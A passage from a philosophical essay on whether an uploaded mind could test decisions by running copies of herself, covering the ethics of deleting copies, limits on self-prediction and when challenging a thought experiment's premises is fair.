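A defender of trial runs can add that the copy starts with all of Ada's values, so she may well endorse the arrangement. Whether she does depends on which values are at stake. Ada and her copy both want someone to cure malaria, if that is Ada's goal, and both can be glad whichever of them lives to see it. But if Ada wants a good job for herself, the copy wants one for *herself*, and a simulated office that closes on Friday doesn't give her one. Philosophers call such a wish *indexical*, because what would satisfy it depends on who has it. Bostrom and Shulman observe that copying a mind whose goals aren't indexical produces a population with identical motives. Ada's wish to know whether she would like the job is indexical, so her copy has less reason to cooperate than a spur on a medical research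 project, though she might still do so out of fellow feeling.

An operator can also keep trying until a copy agrees to cooperate. If she refuses, he restores the saved state and tries a different argument. If each argument has a one in ten chance of working, the chance that a copy agrees within twenty attempts is about 88%, and she won't know about the earlier refusals. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could identify psychological weaknesses that could be exploited in every copy of the same person. They would require informed consent from any digital mind capable of giving it before anyone put it to work, but they don't think consent reliably protects such minds. They say people should try not to create a mind that would probably be miserable, even if it might be glad to exist.

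### Ending, storing and merging

When the trial is over, the operator has to decide what to do with the copy. If he deletes her after an hour, the lost memories cover no more time than some sedatives erase from a patient's memory. Karnofsky makes a similar comparison with a night's sleep in his permanent version. But the patient wakes up and carries on from where she was, whereas after the deletion only Ada carries on, from an earlier point.

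How bad deletion is for the copy depends on what matters in survival. She loses only an hour if it is enough that someone with her plans, attachments and nearly all her memories carries on, but she loses everything if her own stream of experience has to continue. Bostrom and Shulman think "teleportation" from one computer to another could satisfy an upload's interest in survival, but that doesn't help here, because teleportation preserves the upload's latest state and deletion destroys it. The disagreement matters less as trials get longer. After a year in the job, the copy would have friends, habits and opinions that Ada lacks, so even someone who cares only about memories and plans should see deleting the copy as a serious loss.

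Storing an unwanted copy is better than deleting it. LoadBear recommends that an operator who no longer wants an instance pause it, save its current state and, if he can't keep the file, find somebody who will. The licence treats rolling an instance back to its first saved state as much the same as deleting it, and requires the instance's prior consent. That seems right, since restoring the woman who entered the trial does nothing for the one who came out of it. Storage keeps the loss reversible only while somebody pays for the disks, and a copy whom nobody ever restarts is hardly better off than a deleted one.

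Merging would add the copy's memories to Ada's, so at least those memories would survive. Hanson treats merging as a variation on his main scenario. The technology would probably come late, because many of the same synapses will have changed in different ways in Ada and her copy, and someone would have to know how to combine the changes without damaging either set of memories. If the copy had lived through a bad year, merging would not undo its suffering, and Ada would remember it.

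The operator could avoid some deletions by keeping Ada paused during the trial. If the copy likes the job, she can carry on as Ada and accept the offer. Nobody loses any memories, because the copy remembers everything the paused Ada does. If the copy hates the job, the operator wakes Ada to decline and has to store or delete the copy, so the copies at risk of deletion are the ones who had a bad time.

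### Rules for copying

In the relatively hopeful future that Cold Takes describes, uploads may copy themselves if they can guarantee the new copy a reasonably long life. The copy must know its situation, and it owes its creator nothing. The server's owner must also stop running anyone who asks to stop. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a copy lacks this protection and finds that his original has disabled his way out. Under the Cold Takes rules, Ada couldn't run a copy for a week's trial and then delete it. She would have to fund a reasonably long life for it, which could cost billions of dollars at early prices.

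Bostrom and Shulman want regulation of who creates digital minds, partly because a firm or a state may lack a parent's sympathy for what it makes. They say that pirating such a mind can amount to kidnapping, and they want society to be able to monitor privately owned computers. To protect the owners' privacy, a digital mind could inspect the computer, report only whether a crime is taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Hanson gives similar work to police spurs, so protecting copies might depend on making and ending them. He also doubts that limits on copying would hold without strong global coordination and surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage.

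Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, agrees that the safety of emulated minds depends more on institutions than on individual ethics. He expects several competing authorities to protect them better than a central monopoly would, because an upload whose only protector is corrupt or indifferent has no one else to ask for help. But competition mainly helps those who can leave, and Ada's copy can't leave unless somebody moves her file.

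The outside line that LoadBear demands would at least let her ask for that. But she would then know that she was in a trial, and a copy who knows that the office closes on Friday may not behave as Ada would in a real job. If the operator hides the truth to get a better result, the copy can neither complain nor refuse. Hanson supposes that uploads would agree in advance to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality. Ada could sign such an agreement before the copying, but the copy couldn't know when to withdraw from it.

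## Whether running a copy would tell an upload what it will do

Suppose the operator runs the copy Ada asked for. The chips are available, nobody objects, and the copy willingly spends an evening thinking about the job offer, then says yes. How much Ada can learn from this about her own answer depends on how closely her evening will match the copy's, and on whether she hears the result before she decides.

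### When two runs match

If the rule that takes an emulation from one state to the next involves no chance, two instances that start from the same saved state and receive the same inputs will be in the same state after every step. Some video games use this to store replays. The replay file contains only the starting position and a timed list of the player's key presses, and the game recomputes everything else, including the images. If the developers later change even one rule, old replays diverge from the games they recorded.

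An operator could therefore predict Ada's behavior perfectly for an evening. He pauses her, saves her state, runs a copy through three hours of deliberation in a closed virtual room, and records its answer. Then he wakes Ada in an identical room, where she has the same thoughts in the same order and gives the same answer. The copy can run faster than Ada and still match her, as long as the clock in its room shows simulated time.

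Real emulations would probably need random numbers to imitate the unreliability of synapses. Most programs get them from a formula that turns one number into another that looks unrelated. If the formula's current number is part of the saved state, the copy draws the same numbers as Ada. If the program takes its starting number from the clock or from a noisy electronic component, the two runs start to differ almost at once. The operator can prevent this by generating the numbers beforehand and storing them in a file that both instances read.

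Large computers also introduce unintended differences. They round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. In the usual number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 if the machine starts with the last two numbers, and to 0.6000000000000001 if it starts with the first two. On 40,000 linked chips, the signals to a neuron may arrive in a slightly different order on each run. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows the computer somewhat, and a laboratory that only wanted lifelike behaviour might not bother.

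Such tiny differences matter because brains are probably chaotic. Suppose a rounding error of one part in 10¹⁵ doubled every ten seconds of simulated time. This rate is a guess, since no emulated human brain exists to measure. The error would take about 50 doublings, or a little over eight minutes, to grow as large as the quantity it started in. After that, Ada and her copy would have different passing thoughts. They might still give the same answer, because someone who badly needs the money will say yes whatever else she is thinking. Over a year in the job, the two would probably keep the same temperament but make different friends.

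Inputs from other people are harder to match than random numbers. If Ada plans to phone her future manager this evening, the operator would have to know in advance what the manager will say. Keeping Ada in a closed room solves that problem, but she may answer differently there than she would after talking to her sister.

A copy who knows that she is a copy has also received an input that Ada will never get. She can say yes to the job because she won't have to do it. Hiding the fact from the copy helps only if Ada is also unsure which of the two she is, and for an exact match she has to stay unsure all evening. Aaronson (2013) uses the same uncertainty in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* to explain his answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor.

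When the operator can't get an exact match, he can still estimate the odds. He could run 100 copies with different random numbers, and if 93 of them accepted, he could put Ada's chance of accepting at about 93%, give or take five points. At the prices worked out earlier, this would cost $1.2 million to $4.8 million. Aaronson would count it as prediction, since he asks only for accurate probabilities. But he also warns against being impressed by a prediction just because it beats chance. A crude program he once wrote correctly guessed which of two keys people would press next about 70% of the time, without any information about their brains. For an easy decision, Ada's sister might predict as well as the copies, at no cost. For a close one, 55 acceptances out of 100 would do little more than confirm that Ada is undecided.

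A model that needs less computation than a full copy might predict Ada's decision correctly on most evenings. It could not be reliable on all of them, because Ada can base her decision on anything she likes. In Aaronson's example, someone decides according to whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. A predictor that could handle every such case would need all of Ada's memories and habits, and Aaronson sees no practical difference between that predictor and a second Ada.

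### Why a brain might resist copying and an upload would not

Aaronson doubts, for a reason from physics, that anyone could make such a second instance of a biological person. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β can vary continuously. Measuring it yields a single 0 or 1 and destroys the remaining information. A machine also can't copy an unknown qubit without measuring it, a result called the no-cloning theorem. Copying would have to produce (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩), which contains terms such as α² and αβ, but quantum mechanics allows only changes that are linear in α and β.

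The theorem wouldn't matter much if everything important in a brain were classical, and Aaronson accepts that the brain's computation and memory appear to be classical. But he suggests that nature may contain "freebits", qubits whose uncertainty goes back to the initial state of the universe, so that nobody could find out even the probabilities that govern them. If chaos in a brain amplified a few freebits enough to determine whether a neuron fired, no outsider could calculate even the odds of some decisions.

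One commenter objected that brains are unpredictable for plenty of ordinary reasons, and that there was no need to invoke the no-cloning theorem. Aaronson replies that people can always imagine a technology that overcomes an ordinary obstacle, such as a swarm of scanning nanorobots, but no technology could overcome a law of physics. He presents freebits as an idea to investigate, and concedes that the puzzles copying would cause are not evidence that copying is impossible.

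None of this protects Ada from prediction, because her saved state consists of ordinary bits, which a computer can read without disturbing them. Aaronson says that freebits must be qubits because a predictor could learn a classical bit by measuring it. If he is right about brains, the technicians miss something during the scan that helps to settle what the biological original does, so Ada's choices are weaker evidence about that woman's choices. But Ada and her copies all start from the file that the scan produced.

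An operator could make Ada harder to predict by feeding her fresh random numbers from a quantum device throughout the evening. Once produced, the numbers are ordinary bits, so he could record them and replay her evening exactly, as often as he liked. He could not run the evening in advance, because the device would not yet have produced the numbers.

### Whether a computer can simulate itself

The copy in the closed room simulates only Ada. A self-forecast must also simulate the computer that produces it, because Ada hears the forecast during the evening. To predict how she will respond, the operator has to know what the computer will tell her, so he has to simulate the computer while it simulates her. This is a *full self-simulation*, a simulation of a system that includes the computer running the simulation. It seems to require an endless series of computers, each simulating the next.

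It is at least possible for a program to contain a complete description of itself. Take this instruction:

Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the entire instruction, because it uses the same words both as an order and as the text to be written. Programmers use the same method to write programs that print their own text. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) gives the formal version. If we number all programs, some program *n* outputs *n*, whatever its input.

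The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, now called his second recursion theorem. Let Q(*x*, *e*) be any task a computer can perform using some data *x* and the text of a program *e*. Then there is a program that, when given *x*, performs Q with its own text as *e*. To build it, let S(*t*) be the text of a program that, when given *x*, runs program *t* on *t*'s own text and *x*. Let *k* be a program that receives *t* and *x* and performs Q(*x*, S(*t*)). The program we want is S(*k*), because it runs *k* on *k*'s own text and *x*, and so performs Q(*x*, S(*k*)).

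In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) applies this theorem to a computer and its surroundings. In his model, the surroundings have a state *w*, the computer has a state *n*, and time moves in steps. A rule *g* gives the joint state after *t* steps, so (*wₜ*, *nₜ*) = *g*(*t*, *w₀*, *n₀*). He assumes that *g* is deterministic, that a computer can calculate it, and that the surroundings have only finitely many states. The computer must be able to run any program and read in its data from outside, and its memory must be extendable by any finite amount, as often as necessary.

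Under these assumptions, Wolpert proves what he calls the self-simulation lemma. For any future moment Δ*t*, there is a program *n\** that will eventually stop and leave in the computer's memory a complete description of the universe at Δ*t*, including the computer itself. The same program works for every initial state of the surroundings. The proof is short because computing *g*(Δ*t*, *w₀*, *n*) is a task involving data *w₀* and a program *n*, so the recursion theorem supplies a program that performs the task on itself. Another program can find *n\**.

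The endless nesting of computers causes no problem because the program finishes after the moment it describes. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer copies down the initial state of its surroundings and then only counts steps until Δ*t*. Its own state at Δ*t* is easy to write down because it consists of the copied data, the count and a few internal settings. Afterwards, the computer calculates the state of its surroundings at Δ*t* and adds that to its memory. Wolpert admits that one might call this a mild kind of cheating, and gives a variant in which the computer calculates continually.

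Wolpert proves that the result always arrives later than the moment simulated, provided the surroundings have more than one possible state. If the computer had finished by Δ*t*, its memory at Δ*t* would contain its final output, *n*. But the output has to describe both the surroundings and the computer at that moment, so *n* would have to be an encoding of the pair (*w*, *n*), which is impossible because that encoding is longer than *n*. Ada's operator can use a full self-simulation to learn exactly what happened in his data centre at nine o'clock, but only after nine o'clock.

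A real data centre might not meet the assumptions, since its memory is limited. Wolpert claims only that self-simulation is logically possible, and leaves it open whether the no-cloning theorem rules it out in a quantum universe like ours. He also distinguishes self-simulation from making a clone, which lives separately and starts to diverge from the original as soon as it exists. In a full self-simulation, the program reproduces everything, including the person who started it, and that simulated person is running the same program on a simulated computer. Wolpert thinks it is meaningless to ask which of these people is the real one.

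Ada's copy is a clone in this sense. The operator can run the copy without simulating the data centre, so the delay doesn't apply. The delay also doesn't rule out a short forecast about Ada. The proof works because a complete description has to contain itself, but a forecast as short as "Ada will say yes" doesn't, and a computer could easily print it an hour early.

### The chooser who does the opposite

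Such a forecast can still fail if Ada hears it. Suppose she has decided to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. If the operator tells her she will accept, she declines, and vice versa. A forecast she hears is correct only if she still does what was forecast, and neither forecast can meet that condition, even if the copy is perfect and the computer is arbitrarily fast.

Ada needn't be rebellious by nature to defy the forecast, since she might have bet a friend that it would be wrong. A machine could defy a forecast too. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019) discusses simple machines that take in a prediction of their own behaviour and do something else. A lamp wired to switch off when someone types "on", and on when someone types "off", would be such a machine.

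The operator might try giving the copy a forecast too, so that her evening matches Ada's. That forecast would come from a second copy, who gets hers from a third, and so on. If Ada deliberates for 60 minutes and each copy runs five times as fast as the one above her, the first copy takes 12 minutes of outside time, the second 2.4 and the third 0.48. The endless series adds up to 12 + 2.4 + 0.48 + ... = 15 minutes, apparently leaving Ada 45 minutes to spare.

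The third copy needs a speed factor of 125, the fifth 3,125 and the tenth nearly ten million, but the first uploads' hardware might manage about 5. If every copy ran at 5, each would take 12 minutes, and five would use up the hour. An endless series also could never start, because each copy has to wait for the one below her and there is no lowest copy to go first.

So the operator has to stop adding copies at some point, and the innermost copy gets no forecast, which makes her situation different from Ada's. If Ada is contrary, adding more copies doesn't help. If the innermost copy accepts, the one above hears "yes" and declines, the next hears "no" and accepts, and Ada does the opposite of whatever forecast she gets. But if Ada doesn't mind being predicted, the forecast is still right despite this difference. The innermost copy accepts, the next one hears "yes" and also accepts, and further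 copies would only repeat the answer.

For a yes-or-no decision there are just four ways Ada could respond to a forecast.

| If she hears "yes" | If she hears "no" | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | "yes" |
| declines | declines | "no" |
| accepts | declines | either |
| declines | accepts | neither |

The contrary Ada is in the last row. In the third row Ada is suggestible, and the forecast comes true because she hears it.

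### What follows for prediction in general

Several philosophers have used arguments of this kind to show that even a deterministic world can't be fully predicted from inside. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future, even under the laws of classical mechanics. It would need up-to-date information about itself, and taking in that information would change its state. He compared the machine to the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it.

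In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Donald MacKay (1960) considered what a chooser ought to believe about her own coming choice. Suppose a neuroscientist has a complete and correct description of Ada's brain, which implies that she will accept. Believing the description would change her brain, making the description out of date. The neuroscientist could adjust it to be correct if she believed it, but it would then be incorrect if she didn't, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no description of her coming choice that she would be mistaken to reject, even if her brain is entirely mechanical and an onlooker can predict her without error.

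MacKay's argument applies even to the forecasts that come true in the table. A suggestible Ada who hears "yes" and accepts has heard a correct forecast, but she would have been equally right to dismiss it, because "no" would also have come true. The argument seems less troubling for an Ada in the first row, who accepts no matter what she hears. The details of her brain state still depend on what she believes, but her answer doesn't, and the forecast was only about her answer.

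Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if the predictor never announces his forecast. Suppose Ada has the same data as the predictor and an equally good computer. She can repeat his calculation, find out what he has predicted and do the opposite.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson (1966) replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the argument assumes both the predictor and Ada have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out the result of Ada's calculations, so how much he needs to do depends on how much she does, and the reverse is also true. For any given Ada, there may be a predictor with enough time to predict her, and for any given predictor, there may be an Ada with enough time to thwart him. It doesn't follow that both could have enough time against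 each other. In practice, whoever has the faster computer wins, and in the first years of uploading that would almost always be the operator.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Lloyd shows that no general method can determine, for every possible chooser, whether she will reach a decision and what it will be. Since real choosers may have deadlines, he adds a second result for choosers who must answer within a set number of computing steps, with silence counting as no.

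Suppose some method could work out every such chooser's decision within the same number of steps. If the choosers and the problems are numbered, someone could build a chooser who, when faced with problem *k*, works out what chooser *k* would decide about it and decides the opposite. She meets the deadline too, so she also has a number. When she faces the problem with that number, she must decide the opposite of what she decides, which is impossible. So any general method must sometimes take longer than the chooser it predicts. Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself, and suggests that this is why our choices feel free.

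These results are correct, but they don't prevent Ada's copy from finishing first. They concern the number of computational steps, and a copy with a speed factor of 5 can go through the same steps in a fifth of the time. Lloyd imagines a simulated brain reaching its owner's decision before she does, and says she would find it demoralising. The results also concern methods that must work for every possible chooser, while particular choices can be much easier to predict. Lloyd says that for years he studied the menu of a restaurant in Santa Fe at length and always ordered the chile rellenos. He says his wife knew this all along, and she presumably did much less computing to predict his order than he did to choose it.

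Aaronson is also unimpressed by limits on self-prediction, because they don't stop anyone else from predicting us. To predict Bob, Alice needs only a little more computing power than Bob has. In the theory of computation, a program that takes *n*^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps. If *n* is a million, the simulation takes about 0.14% more work, leaving aside fixed overheads. These limits therefore can't protect Ada's privacy from her operator, which has to come from the law or from her control of her saved state.

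Ismael's machines help explain why determinism and unpredictability can coexist. Someone outside the lamp's world could work out everything that happens in it, including what the predictor types and how the lamp responds. The predictor inside can't use the same knowledge to tell the lamp correctly what it will do, because the announcement is one of the causes of what the lamp does. Svozil similarly distinguishes determinism from predictability. A computer may be fully deterministic and even contain a complete description of itself, but there is still no general method for answering some questions about its future behaviour.

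### Forecasts that can be right

The easiest way to protect a forecast is to keep it from Ada until she has decided. The operator runs a copy who gets no forecast, seals the copy's answer in an envelope, and lets Ada open it after she has made her choice. Aaronson mentions this method, along with an encrypted message whose key arrives later, and thinks that if such forecasts were reliably correct, they would change Bob's view of himself as radically as advance warning would. A sealed forecast can't help Ada make up her mind, but it could be very useful to her employer, who might run copies with lower and lower salary offers until one declined, and then offer Ada slightly more than that copy refused.

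Ada can also hear what she would have done without a forecast. "If nobody had told you anything, you would have accepted" remains true even if she then declines out of spite. This is often what she wants to know, particularly if the copy explains why she accepted. Ada may learn that the copy talked herself into taking the job to avoid disappointing someone, and can then decide whether that is a good reason.

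A forecast can sometimes also allow for its own effect. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster can publish a correct prediction when publication changes how people vote. Let *p* be the share predicted for a candidate and R(*p*) the share she receives after the prediction is published. If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction never causes a jump in the vote, then R(*p*) = *p* for some *p*. At *p* = 0 the actual share can't be below the prediction, and at *p* = 1 it can't be above it, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. Suppose a candidate would get 52% if the prediction were 50%, and each extra point in the prediction adds a fifth of a point to her vote. Then R(*p*) = 0.52 + 0.2(*p* − 0.5), and a published prediction of 52.5% comes true.

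Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached a similar result in the same year, in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They considered, among other things, prices, which can change because producers react to a forecast. They showed that if a private prediction is possible, a correct public one can be possible too, as long as people's reactions are bounded and continuous.

Ada's decision is not continuous, because she can only accept the job or decline it. But the operator could announce a probability that she will accept. Suppose her chance of accepting is R(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.3*p* after she hears a forecast of *p*, so a higher forecast makes her slightly less likely to accept. A forecast of about 62% is then correct. If she reacts more strongly, with R(*p*) = 1 − *p*, the only correct forecast is 50%, which doesn't help the operator predict her choice. If she always declines when the forecast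 is above 50% and accepts otherwise, her chance of accepting drops from 100% to 0% as the forecast passes 50%, and no forecast is correct.

The operator needs only two runs to find a correct yes-or-no forecast. He tells one copy that she will accept and the other that she will decline, at the same point in the evening and in the same form of words. With three hours of deliberation each at a speed factor of 5, the runs together take 72 minutes and cost $24,000 to $96,000. If either copy does what he predicted, he can give Ada the same message at the same point, and the forecast will be right as long as her evening matches the copy's. He has to deceive the copies, because he hasn't yet worked out the forecast he gives them. If both copies do what he predicted, he can choose Ada's answer by choosing which forecast to give her.

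If neither copy does, Ada cannot have a correct forecast of her answer before she gives it, although she can still learn what she would have said if left alone. She also can't have a complete advance description of herself and the computer that produces it, however cooperative she is. A trial of the job avoids both limits, because the copy reports what her week in the office was like, and that report is still true if Ada turns the job down purely to be contrary.

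## When objecting to the assumption is fighting the hypothetical

Someone may doubt that Ada could run copies of herself because of the price, the need for the operator's permission, or the logic of predicting one's own behavior. If they raise any of these doubts when discussing a thought experiment, others may reply that they are fighting the hypothetical. Whether that reply is fair depends on the doubt and on what the thought experiment is supposed to establish.

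Suppose a woman posts a puzzle on a forum about an upload who can run a copy of herself whenever she likes. The upload has a copy spend a year in a job she is considering, and the copy reports that the year was miserable. Should the upload treat this report like a memory of her own, or like a warning from a twin sister? A man comments that the first uploads couldn't do this, because they would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run, on somebody else's computer. She tells him that he is fighting the hypothetical. He says that the puzzle is then only a fantasy. She replies that it isn't, because the first uploads will use copies to make much better decisions than we do, and will even know what they are going to decide before they decide it.

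Her complaint was fair when she made it, since the price of computing has no bearing on how to treat an accurate report. But she ends with a prediction about real uploads, and his point about price is a good reason to doubt it. She also assumes uploads have an ability that some of them could not have at any price.

### Why accept the terms at all

Much of the debate about hypotheticals took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* (2012), a post there by a user called TimS, criticizes the practice with an example from law teaching. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American criminal law, people knowingly cause a death only if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside, and Charlie dies. But Bob had thrown salt over his shoulder and sincerely believed that this would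 keep everyone in the house safe. By the Code's definition, he did not knowingly kill Charlie.

A student might object that no jury would believe Bob. That is probably true, but the teacher was asking what "knowingly" means, and the student is now talking about how lawyers prove things at trial. TimS thinks that people who challenge the premises of a hypothetical are changing the subject in the same way, often without realising it. He doesn't think this is always wrong. In a later edit he stated his thesis as "Notice and Justify changing the subject".

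In *The Least Convenient Possible World* (2009), Scott Alexander gives another reason for accepting a thought experiment's terms. He asked a friend whether a surgeon should kill a healthy traveller whose organs would save ten patients. The friend replied that the traveller's organs probably wouldn't match. Alexander agreed about the biology, but thought the reply let his friend avoid finding out what he thought about killing one person to save ten. He advises imagining a world in which your favourite excuse fails, and then answering. You can then reject the whole basis of the argument, or accept it and name the fact that stops it from applying to the real world. LessWrong's *Least convenient possible world*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, adds that if the imagined world is almost impossible, you should accept that the argument is valid and dispute its application.

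Suppose a critic rejects Ada's trial run because she couldn't afford it. We can stipulate that the computer is free and the operator agrees, then ask again. If the critic still objects, because the copy would have the miserable year in Ada's place, then the main objection was moral rather than financial. If the critic no longer objects, the disagreement was about economics, and the two sides can look up prices.

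In *Hypotheticals: The Direct Application Fallacy* (2018), Chris Leong says it is a mistake to think that an imagined situation matters only if it could happen. Physics teachers leave out air resistance so that students can learn how things fall before learning about drag. An extreme case can also show where a rule fails, which is useful to know even if the case never arises. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Econlib (2014) quotes in a defence of hypotheticals, compares them to a tool for logical analysis. To find out whether one factor matters, it helps to compare two cases that differ only in that factor, and such pairs are rare in real life.

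In ordinary life, the only person who has all your memories up to last year is you, and you have also lived through the year since. Copying appeals to philosophers because it separates having those memories from having lived through that year, and does so more neatly than even the closest twins could. Ada's copy shares Ada's memories up to the start of the trial and then lives through a year that Ada doesn't.

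### When the terms are the problem

The most common reply to TimS was that some hypotheticals already contain their conclusions. One commenter wrote that if you accept such a hypothetical, you have lost the argument, whatever its merits. Another pointed out that a valid argument can reach any conclusion if its premises are strong enough. TimS agreed that it is acceptable to dodge loaded questions, but thought it even better to say openly that they are loaded.

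It isn't always obvious when a question is loaded. A commenter on the same post described an argument about whether liberty is good in itself or only for its results. His opponent had asked him whether a society would be good if a few people held all authority but there was no injustice and no violations of rights. He refused to answer, saying that concentrated power leads to injustice. If the question was only whether liberty matters apart from its results, the opponent needed to hold the results fixed, and the refusal missed the point. The same objection would have been a good answer to someone who went on to recommend giving a few people all the power in a real country.

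A loaded question about uploads might be, "Uploads consult their copies before every important choice and so never regret one, so wouldn't it be better to be an upload?" The description includes "and so never regret one", but that claim should be the conclusion of an argument. Ada could get an accurate report from her copy and still regret her choice, because both options were bad or because the job changed after she took it.

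Other commenters complained that hypotheticals require them to be certain of things that nobody could know. One had taken a moral quiz in which he had to suppose that he could save five falling children only by stabbing a fireman and pulling him off his ladder, so that the fireman's body would cushion their fall. He doubted that he could ever be even 1% confident of that. A thought experiment about uploads may likewise stipulate that Ada *knows* her copy is faithful, but a real Ada would have to take the word of an operator who might have saved money by using a coarser model. Someone in the thread suggested lowering the certainty to 99% and checking whether the answer changes. If Ada should still follow the report, the stipulation only saved time, but if her decision depends on the last 1%, the stipulation hid the difficult part of the problem.

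Several people worried more about the reactions the cases provoke than about the terms. We learned our moral reflexes in ordinary situations, so they may be no guide to very strange ones. A reflex that gives a silly answer in a strange case may still be sensible in daily life. For instance, most people are more reluctant to cause harm than to allow it, and one commenter defends this reluctance by arguing that unusual actions are much more likely to hurt someone than to help. So when a reader feels that Ada must not delete a copy after an hour, the feeling may come from a rule about people who can't be restored from a saved state. The feeling may still be right, but it needs an argument to support it.

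Asking for missing details is different from rejecting the terms of a hypothetical. In a later LessWrong thread, one participant gave "how much energy would it take to travel back to 1983?" as an example of a question too incomplete to discuss, and another supplied some assumptions and worked out an answer. The post's author replied that asking for clarification doesn't count as fighting the hypothetical. That must be right, because the person asking accepts every stipulation and wants to know what else is true.

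Authors can prevent some of these quarrels by asking a narrower question. A commenter on *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* suggests asking which choice in Newcomb's problem has the higher expected payout, instead of what you would do. The woman in the invented exchange could have asked how much weight an upload should give to one accurate report from one copy. This works less well for moral cases, as the commenter admits, because the author often wants to find out which considerations the reader will raise.

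### How far philosophers trust imaginary people

Derek Parfit used teleporters and divided brains throughout *Reasons and Persons* (1984), so he had to say when an impossible case is worth considering. He called a case *deeply impossible* if it would break the laws of nature, and *merely technically impossible* if we only lack the means to bring it about. Even a deeply impossible thought experiment can still be useful. Einstein, for example, asked what he would see if he travelled alongside a beam of light, which nobody could ever do. But Parfit added that impossibility can make a case irrelevant to some questions.

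Parfit's own example shows how to tell when an objection is fighting the hypothetical. He imagined surgeons dividing his brain and transplanting each half into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories. The operation is impossible in practice, but no view about what people are depends on whether surgeons can do it. It would matter if a stream of consciousness could never divide, because that might be evidence that each of us is an indivisible soul. Parfit thought that patients whose brain halves had been disconnected showed that a stream of consciousness can divide.

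By this standard, the price of running Ada's copy is a technical obstacle, because nobody's theory of the self depends on the price of memory. The operator's refusal isn't even a technical obstacle. Aaronson's suggestion that physics might prevent anyone from copying a living brain is more serious. If he is right, copying a biological person is deeply impossible, for a reason connected with what that person is. Anyone using a thought experiment that copies biological people would then have to explain why this doesn't matter, unlike someone using one about uploads, whose saved states are ordinary data.

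Kathleen Wilkes rejected most such cases in *Real People: Personal Identity without Thought Experiments* (1988). She argued that a good thought experiment in science makes clear what stays the same and what changes, and that the ones about persons do not. If we imagine that people sometimes split in two like amoebas, we need to know how often it happens, whether they can predict or prevent it, and what happens to their marriages, property and promises. Our idea of a person developed among people who never split. Wilkes thinks that until somebody describes the other world, we have no basis for saying what we would think about splitting if we lived there.

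The words "whenever she likes" leave a similar gap. If every upload can start copies at will, we don't know who pays a copy's debts, whether a contract with Ada binds all her instances, or whether an employer would still make an offer to one person. Even "her decision" might mean something slightly different. Wilkes's objection is strong against arguments about how we would think of ourselves if copying were common. It is much weaker against a case in which one copy spends one evening in a closed room, because an author can describe everything relevant in a paragraph. Hanson's *The Age of Em* can be read as a partial answer to Wilkes, since it fills in the wages, laws and customs of a world full of copies, whether or not one believes the details.

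Tamar Gendler argues in *Exceptional Persons* (1998) that our reaction to an exceptional case doesn't necessarily tell us what explains the normal one. Many people feel that if Parfit divided, he would have good reason to care about both people who woke up, although he could hardly be identical to both. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Gendler replies that we may extend our concern to these people because their case resembles ordinary survival, in which identity does matter.

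Her point applies to the puzzle about the miserable year. Suppose we feel that the upload should trust the copy's account as much as her own memory. We could conclude that it never mattered whose memory it was. But perhaps we trust the copy only because the case is so much like remembering, and would have no idea what to say if people didn't normally learn about their own past by remembering.

Jonathan Dancy, in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985), doubts that we can carry a moral verdict from an imaginary case to a real one. An imaginary case has only the features its author gives it, but a real one has indefinitely many, and any of them may change how much the others count. For example, an operator in a story may seem to do nothing wrong by deleting a copy who agreed to this beforehand. But a real copy might have agreed only after nineteen other copies refused, or might have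 made a friend during the trial. We would have to judge the real case on its own, and the story could at most remind us to ask about consent.

Jakob Elster is more lenient in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011). He considers the objections that moral principles are meant to guide us in this world, so cases from other worlds can't test them, and that our intuitions can't cope with such cases. He thinks the difficulty of imagining outlandish cases properly is a reason to use them carefully, but not to give them up. If someone claims that uploads may *always* treat their copies as they like, a bizarre counterexample is fair, because the claim covers bizarre cases too. But we should trust our reaction to a trillion suffering copies less than our reaction to two, because nobody can picture a trillion copies.

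The blog post *On Thought Experiments* sets a stricter standard, taken from the book *Weighing Animal Welfare*. A good thought experiment should be easy to understand, rule out irrelevant influences on our judgment, not stir up bias, and avoid questions that evidence could settle. Thought experiments about uploads do badly on the first requirement, which excludes unfamiliar concepts, very large numbers and anything that contradicts normal experience. If we applied it strictly, we could hardly discuss copying at all, because no everyday example can replace a case that involves two of the same person.

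The requirement about evidence is more useful. The post's example is the terrorist who knows where a bomb is about to go off. Whether torturing him could be right in principle is a philosophical question, but nobody can justify a real policy of torture without also establishing, as matters of fact, whether tortured people tell the truth and whether the police ever face this situation. Similarly, what Ada should do with an accurate report is a separate question from how often an upload could get one, and imagining the report more vividly won't help answer the second.

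### Four kinds of objection

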